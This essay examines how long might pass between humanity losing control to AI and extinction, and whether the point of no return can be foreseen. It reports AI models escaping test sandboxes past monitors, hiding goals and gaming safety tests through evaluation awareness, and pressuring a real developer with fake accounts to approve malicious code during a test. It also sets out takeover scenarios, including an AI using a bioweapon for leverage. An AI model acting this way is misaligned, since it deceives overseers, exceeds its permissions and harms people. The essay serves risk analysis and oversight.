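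The AI Futures Project also judged that actual progress had been about 70–90% as fast as in its scenario. The scenario put the end of plausible human control in December 2027, 32 months after publication. Reaching that point would take 36 months at 90% of the scenario's pace and 46 months at 70%, which moves the date to between spring 2028 and early 2029.

The two calculations roughly agree, but both assume that the rest of the story would unfold as written. Very fast takeoffs are less likely in the group's newer model, because it accounts for the time needed to train a new system before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. Lifland adjusts toward faster takeoffs because the model leaves out AI that designs and makes chips. The forecasters are also very uncertain. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland for the update, gives Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January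 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All these forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible and that no government slows it down.

None of the updates forecasts when AI will be self-sufficient, so they change only the date when people lose control. If that date were a year later than in the scenario but robots were ready on the original schedule, the interval would be a year shorter.

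Kokotajlo's evidence to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 was also about the start of the process. In the spoken version, reproduced in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026), he put the chance that companies will have automated AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. He fears that if far more capable systems then misbehave, "we may not notice until it is too late". He gave no date for a loss of control and did not mention extinction. He asked the government to slow the race, for example by getting developers to cut the share of their computing power used for AI research from around half to 10%.

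*AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence, would slow research, force developers to be more open, and spread power across more companies and countries, Axios reported. The group calls it the least bad plan it knows of. Despite the year in its title, the plan is not a prediction, Kokotajlo says in a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

If a delay failed to prevent a loss of control, it could also shorten the interval between that loss and extinction. By 2040 the world might have hundreds of millions of capable robots, and an AI that took control then would have much less left to build. This isn't a strong argument against delay, since the extra years are for preventing a loss of control in the first place. But the interval after a later loss of control may be shorter than the two and a half years in *AI 2027*.

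### All at once, or over decades

Some people expect almost no interval between the two dates. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful enough AI would look at least as deadly as everybody on Earth dropping dead within the same second. For that to happen, the AI would need to secure its power, its self-sufficiency and its weapon before anyone noticed. A superintelligence might do this with tiny self-copying machines, without the long wait for factories and robots to be built.

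Even if loss of control and extinction came on the same afternoon, the point of no return could come months earlier, because the AI would need time to prepare. Suppose an AI prepared in secret for three months, during which nobody died or took orders from it. People could have switched it off on any of those days if they had known. But if they had no realistic way of finding out, their last chance was already gone when the preparation began.

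Billions of people could also die within days of an AI takeover without extinction following soon. In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*, a scenario Lifland mentions, an AI releases a biological weapon and then gives vaccines only to countries that agree to help it. Most of the deaths happen during the takeover, but the AI still needs the survivors' labour.

At the other extreme, people might die out decades after the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe, or live on indefinitely. Greenblatt estimates that if AI takes over, there is a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years.

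For the next few years, the shortage of capable robots is evidence against the view that extinction would follow loss of control almost immediately. AI software is advancing extremely fast, but capable robots are still scarce. If people lost control in 2028 or 2029, an AI that aimed to keep running would probably need at least a few years to build enough robots to do without them. Predicting near-simultaneous extinction therefore requires assuming that the AI finds a shortcut, perhaps through biology. This argument weakens as more robots are built.

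The gradual view also has a weakness, because a long interval between the two events requires something to keep people alive once machines can replace human workers. Either the AI systems must have some wish to spare people, or their industry must grow slowly enough to leave people alone. So a forecast of thirty years between loss of control and extinction is partly a forecast of the AI systems' goals, which are much harder to predict than factory output.

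### Probabilities for two different events

Christiano was unusually careful to separate the events in April 2023, when he listed his probabilities:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% |
| Most people die because of a takeover | 11% |
| Most people die for other reasons | 9% |
| Humanity irreversibly spoils its future | 46% |

Christiano's figures for deaths and for a spoiled future cover the ten years after AI becomes powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He asked readers to treat all his numbers as having "0.5 significant figures" and said he gave different ones on different days. The numbers are now more than three years old, and his 2026 statement doesn't give a new one for each event.

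Christiano's old estimates still show how the outcomes relate. Even if every case in which most people died also counted as a ruined future, those cases would account for only 20 of the 46 percentage points. In the other 26, humanity would have ruined its prospects within ten years while at least half the population was still alive. Christiano therefore thought a permanent catastrophe would more likely than not leave most people alive at first.

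Dividing Christiano's 11% by his 22% suggests that half of all takeovers would kill most people within ten years. One reader pointed out that the eventual share could be higher, because this leaves out later deaths. Christiano defined "most people" as more than half, and none of his figures is a probability of extinction.

Expert surveys usually distinguish even less between the two catastrophes. In 2023 AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and asked some of them how likely it was that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. A researcher who sees a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and no chance that humanity survives but loses control would give the same answer as one who sees a 5% chance of permanent subjection and no chance of extinction.

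Other respondents got a version of the question that named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause. That is a narrower event, so it can't be more probable, yet their median answer was higher, at 10%. The wording evidently affects the answers considerably. The surveys are good evidence that many researchers take some permanent catastrophe seriously, but they provide no evidence about the interval between the two dates.

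More recent forecasts distinguish the two events but seldom include a number for each. Stan (2026), in *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, reports that Coxon told the New York City Council in October 2026 that on the current path it was "more likely than not that humanity loses control to these AIs", and that this "could end in human extinction". Coxon thus gave loss of control a probability above 50% but described extinction only as a possible result. At the same hearing Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta could not say how large the risk was, according to Gioino (2026), in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control*.

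People who give both numbers can disagree widely about how much of the risk of doom is a risk of extinction within a few decades. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told the podcast Doom Debates that he saw about a 12% chance of doom and at least a 9% chance of extinction by 2050, which is at least three quarters of the total. A critic who thought that share far too high gave 60% for doom but only 10% for extinction by 2050, a share of one in six. Their estimates of extinction by 2050 are close, but the critic's figures leave a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which people are still alive in 2050, while Buterin's leave at most about 3%.

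A survey could reveal such differences by asking first for the chance that humanity permanently loses control to AI by 2050, and then for the chance that, if it does, anyone is still alive ten years later.

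## Whether the point of no return could be recognised in advance

People who hoped to act before the point of no return would have to recognise that it was near and get enough others to agree in time. These are separate tasks, because governments might disbelieve a correct forecast or all agree on a wrong one. Anyone unsure whether the point had already passed would also have to work that out.

Knowing that the point has passed is probably the hardest of these tasks. It has passed only if people's best chance of keeping or regaining control stays low for good, so anyone who says it has passed is predicting that nothing later will raise that chance. Wrongly believing that it is too late is also a worse mistake than wrongly believing there is still time, because it leads people to give up a chance they still had rather than just waste some effort.

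### A 12-month warning and an 18-month response

Suppose a worldwide halt to dangerous AI development would prevent a loss of control only if it took effect by January 2030, and governments need 18 months to arrange one. They have to start by July 2028. If a halt is their only plan, that month is their point of no return. Now suppose a clear sign of danger appears in January 2029. Even if governments start that day, the halt takes effect in July 2030, six months too late.

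The response therefore has to begin before the sign appears, or take less time. If the sign comes *L* months before the deadline, the margin is

*L* − (*r* + *a* + *c*)

where *r* is the time it takes people to notice and report the sign, *a* the time to agree on a response and *c* the time to carry it out. The figures below are invented.

| | No preparation | Preparation in advance |
|---|---|---|
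| Warning before the deadline | 12 months | 12 months |
| Noticing and reporting | 4 months | 1 month |
| Agreeing | 8 months | 3 months |
| Carrying it out | 6 months | 3 months |
| **Result** | 6 months late | 5 months early |

The sign is the same in both columns, but the columns differ in whether governments have already negotiated the terms of a halt, decided what would trigger it and installed the means to enforce it. This preparation can make up for poor foresight and is easier to achieve than better foresight.

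### What people could measure

The table lists six things that might show how near the point is.

| Indicator | What it measures | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| AI's share of AI research | How close AI is to improving itself without people | At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February |
| Length of tasks done unaided | How long a system can work without correction | Too long for METR's hardest software tasks to set an upper limit in June 2026 |
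| Ability to escape, run and copy itself | Whether people could still find and stop every copy | Known only in part: one model got out of a weak test environment unnoticed in 45% of its attempts |
| Roles in government and defence | How much power AI systems could use without seizing any | No standard measure |
| Tested shutdown plans | Whether people could stop AI in practice | In 2025, no clear threshold for starting an emergency response |
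| People that AI systems depend on | Whether the systems could survive without humanity | Tens of millions, by Cotra's guess |

The figure for AI research comes from Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site IT之家, explains the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. "Leading" means that the AI does most of a task from high-level instructions while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously.

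An obvious weakness is that Claude graded itself. The number is also hard to convert into a date, because the two published figures fit a straight line and an S-shaped curve equally well. If the share keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, Claude will lead 51% of the work in February 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds (the share done by AI divided by the share not done by AI) grow by a constant factor every six months. The odds grew about 35-fold between February and August, and another 35-fold increase would take the share to 92% by February 2027.

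METR, an outside evaluation group, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI, and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

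METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a human would need for the software tasks that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. It bears on control because a system that can work for a week without correction can spend that week pursuing a wrong goal. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 systems. It found that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A smooth trend in the time horizon can therefore hide changes in the underlying pace of progress.

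The measure is also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. In June, METR (2026) tried Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, warned that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. Results at the top of the measure's range show that progress has been fast, but not how far it has gone.

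The 45% figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models. AISI gave models a chance to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded three times as often as any earlier model. However, the 45% figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version without its usual safeguards. The monitor also caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. An escaped system would still need money, computers and somewhere to hide.

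If people lose control gradually, AI's roles in government and defence may matter more than any of these abilities. Stix and colleagues recommend looking at where an AI system works, what it can reach and what it has permission to do, because those are easier to observe than its abilities or goals. An army that uses AI to transcribe old documents takes a much smaller risk than one that uses the same AI to choose targets. Governments could count the decisions that AI systems make without human approval, or the departments that could operate for a week without them, though military secrecy would leave gaps in any public count.

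Shutdown plans are unusual among these indicators because they concern what people can do. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers write escalation protocols and practise them regularly. It would be useful to record how many hours pass in these exercises between the order to stop and the last machine stopping. An untested plan might fail because a phone number is out of date, which people can correct regardless of how AI capabilities change.

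The number of people AI depends on is a poor guide to the point of no return, because AI systems could take control while they still needed millions of workers.

### Lines drawn in advance

People can decide in advance how much danger is too much, rather than wait for signs of danger and then argue about them. Stix and colleagues' "state of vulnerability" is one such threshold. A society enters this state once an AI system has, or could get by itself, enough ability, resources and access to cause a loss of control if something went wrong. People might bring this about by giving AI important jobs to save money or keep up with rivals. An AI might also bring it about by exploiting flaws to gain access that nobody meant it to have.

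The failure could be misalignment, but an ordinary malfunction might be enough. For example, users of two early language models found that certain rare strings of text produced bizarre answers. Stix and colleagues think a society in this state would probably lose control eventually, because it would have to avoid a serious enough failure every year. If the chance of such a failure were 2% a year, the chance of at least one over fifty years would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

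A state of vulnerability would normally come before the point of no return, since people could still take away the AI's access. That makes it a useful warning threshold, but it is hard to recognise. Stix and colleagues admit they don't know when society will cross it. They also describe a "suspended" loss of control, which is on its way but delayed, for instance because an AI is still accumulating resources. People in that situation might not know they were in it, or what was delaying the disaster.

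AI companies' safety policies set more specific thresholds, naming abilities that call for stronger precautions once a model has them. In 2025, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. One of Google DeepMind's would be met if AI had substantially accelerated AI progress compared with historical rates. Stix and colleagues point out that neither threshold refers to loss of control, and that nobody knows what level of any ability would make such a loss possible. Thresholds for single abilities can also miss dangerous combinations of abilities.

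Anthropic's experience in 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold, even a numerical one. In a public report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but still less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just under two and a higher figure described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

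METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models of 15 July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a stronger claim from METR's Ajeya Cotra, that a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

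No one in this dispute claimed that it was too late. But the dispute concerned a threshold the company had set for itself, and METR had far better access than outsiders usually get. METR published its review on 5 November, nearly four months after the date of the models it covered. If an 18-month response had to wait for that review, most of a 12-month warning would still be left, but a four-month warning would be gone. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated AI research, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Revising a threshold may be sensible when people learn more, but it makes it harder for outsiders to hold a company to what it said earlier.

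### Why the signs might not look alarming

A misaligned system that plans ahead has reason to behave well while people are watching. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes how such a system might help build its own successors and pass its goals to them. Because it would be hiding those goals, its developer could give it this work without knowing it was misaligned. Each new model might then pass more safety tests than the last, and people would take this as evidence that alignment was improving.

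Tests are less informative when a model suspects it is being tested. In one AISI evaluation before the release of Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of runs. A model that suspects a test isn't necessarily being deceptive, and it might behave the same way without that suspicion. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic has barely estimated how much such suspicion changes the model's behaviour. By Anthropic's count, awareness of being tested influenced a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

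Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 10% chance of being misaligned. An aligned model passes a safety test 99% of the time, while a misaligned one that doesn't recognise the test passes 20% of the time. A pass then reduces the chance of misalignment from 10% to about 2%. If the misaligned model recognises the test and passes 95% of the time, a pass reduces the chance only to 9.6%, so the developer learns almost nothing.

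Developers and testers already disagree about evidence of this kind. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested. The test scores fit both explanations, though greater test awareness would be a reason to worry rather than relax.

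Watching models at work is an alternative to testing them, but it is becoming less reliable too. In May 2026, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews and concluded that the foundations of current oversight would probably erode unless people acted to preserve them. One of those foundations is the reasoning that models write down as they work. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". Monitoring still works fairly well when bad behaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) points out that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time, which would leave less evidence that the improvement was real.

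Even honest systems might give no clear signal. If AI takes over a little more of a ministry's work every month, no single month stands out as the time to object. Anthropic's risk report also lists the opposite worry, that important abilities might change suddenly as models grow. A sudden change could happen before people had time to react.

The benefits of AI would make a warning harder to believe. People would trust a system that had cured diseases and balanced budgets for three years, but a misaligned system that was waiting to act would have won the same trust. Stopping the system would also mean giving up the benefits. Support for a halt might therefore be weakest when the danger was greatest, unless something else had frightened people.

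The evidence may also be secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from rival developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could see it. Governments would find it hard to agree on a costly halt if they could not examine the evidence for it. *AI 2027* is fiction, but its inconclusive memo and 6–4 committee vote are a believable way for a warning to fail.

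### Lessons from lakes and ocean currents

Ecologists and climate scientists have looked for early warnings of a different kind of threshold, the tipping point at which a lake can suddenly turn from clear to murky, or an ocean current might collapse after weakening slowly for decades. Such a system often takes longer to recover from small disturbances as it nears its tipping point. Scientists call this critical slowing down, and they can look for it without knowing exactly where the tipping point is.

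Suppose a disturbance shrinks in proportion to e^(−*kt*), where *k* is the recovery rate per year. From one year to the next, a share *α* = e^(−*k*) of it remains. If random disturbances with variance *s*² arrive every year, the system's total variance settles at

*s*² / (1 − *α*²)

When *k* falls from 1 to 0.1, *α* rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows nearly fivefold. The lake's fluctuations become larger and last longer, although its average condition may hardly have changed.

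Researchers have detected early warning signs of a major ecological change in at least one real lake. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues gradually added predatory fish to an American lake and reported in 2011 that warning signs had appeared more than a year before its food web finished changing. Predicting the date of a change is harder. In 2023 Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used similar signals to estimate when the Atlantic's overturning circulation might collapse, and their 95% range ran from 2025 to 2095. A 70-year range would be little help to anyone deciding when to begin an 18-month response.

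The statistics ecologists use to anticipate abrupt changes in lakes probably don't carry over to AI. They work best when a system stays close to an equilibrium, the pressure on it changes slowly, and scientists have a long record of comparable measurements. AI development has no equilibrium, it changes within months, and today's models are barely comparable with those of three years ago. Unlike a lake, an AI system may also detect that it is being measured and behave differently.

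Measuring recovery may still be useful, because small failures of control already happen. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reviewed four break-ins by Claude models. One happened in January, but Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it only in August. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. That seven-month delay is only one measurement, but if the time between incidents and their discovery kept growing, people would have reason to think they were losing control.

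A ministry could test how well it manages without AI by switching off its AI systems for one day each year and recording how long it took to restore normal service. If that time rose from two hours to two days and then to two weeks, its staff would be losing the ability to manage without AI, even if the service was better than ever on every other day.

### Warning incidents and false alarms

Sceptics about sudden catastrophe expect visible, recoverable failures to come first. They think immature systems will make mistakes, people will notice, and regulators and companies will respond before the systems become more powerful. On this view, nobody needs to predict the point of no return, because people will learn how to avoid it from smaller accidents.

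Events in 2026 partly support this. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task by taking actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code. AISI noticed, published a report and paused its riskiest cyber tests. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute restricted internet access and began monitoring runs in real time, then resumed most testing about two months after the report.

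One reply is that visible failures mostly come from systems that can't hide them or don't try. Taylor, *Loss of Oversight*'s lead author, personally thinks overseers can now usually catch AI systems that deliberately misbehave. But he suspects overseers may be playing on "easy mode" compared with what is coming. If developers fix every failure they see, the remaining failures will increasingly be ones they can't see. A long period without visible failures could then mean either that the systems had become safe or that the monitoring had stopped working.

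The scale of the response matters as well. After the incident, AISI sensibly changed how it ran its own tests, but this fell far short of a worldwide halt, and developers went on releasing stronger models in the autumn. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and the cost of computing were already straining evaluators in July, the month OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Stix and colleagues list as open questions which small incidents foreshadow larger ones and what action each should trigger. The sceptics were right that warning incidents would come, but it is much less clear whether such incidents lead to a large enough response.

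False alarms have costs too. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a point of no return lies within the next two years. An alarm goes off in 80% of the cases where it does and 20% of the cases where it doesn't. The chance that an alarm is correct is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31%

More than two alarms in three would be false. A halt might still be worth it, since the loss it could prevent is enormous. But it would delay medicines, cost a great deal of money and perhaps give an advantage to any country that ignored it. If governments stopped AI development over a false alarm, they would be slower to stop it again, and the next alarm might be real. Stix and colleagues worry that raising false alarms over minor failures could make people sceptical about loss of control altogether.

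The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues, in *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, that there is a strong chance nobody will know when such AI will arrive until it is too late to act. When the physicist Leo Szilard helped to warn the American government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first bomb would be ready in six years. Forecasts of AI have often been too slow. Between 2021 and 2023, the forecasting site Metaculus moved its estimate for the first truly general AI from 2049 to 2033.

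This is a good argument against waiting for an exact date, but it doesn't help anyone choose when to act, because it would have applied equally well in 1960. A better answer is that more disruptive responses should require stronger evidence. Weak signs justify shutdown drills, incident reporting and a draft treaty, which do little harm if the alarm is false. These measures also shorten the time needed for a halt, so governments could wait for stronger evidence before ordering one.

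### How near current systems are

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, judged that existing systems lacked the abilities to cause a loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. AI has changed a lot in the ten months since. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research work when the report appeared and 26% by August, and models have since broken out of test environments and affected real people.

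Even so, later evidence mostly supports the judgement. METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.2 and was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research; Anthropic published the assessment with the model in November. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. A system that can't yet replace a research team would have great trouble overpowering every government. But the evidence for how far away that ability remains has weakened, because the hardest tests no longer set an upper limit on what models can do and models often identify a situation as a possible test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) states that alignment is not solved.

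The judgement is also about what AI systems can do now, whereas the point of no return depends on how long people would need to respond. The two rough calculations based on *AI 2027* put the last plausible chance of human control between spring 2028 and early 2029. If that were right and a halt took 18 months to arrange, governments would have to begin between October 2026 and August 2027. Both assumptions could easily be wrong by years, but someone who accepts them should think the time to begin has arrived or soon will, even though no existing system could take control.
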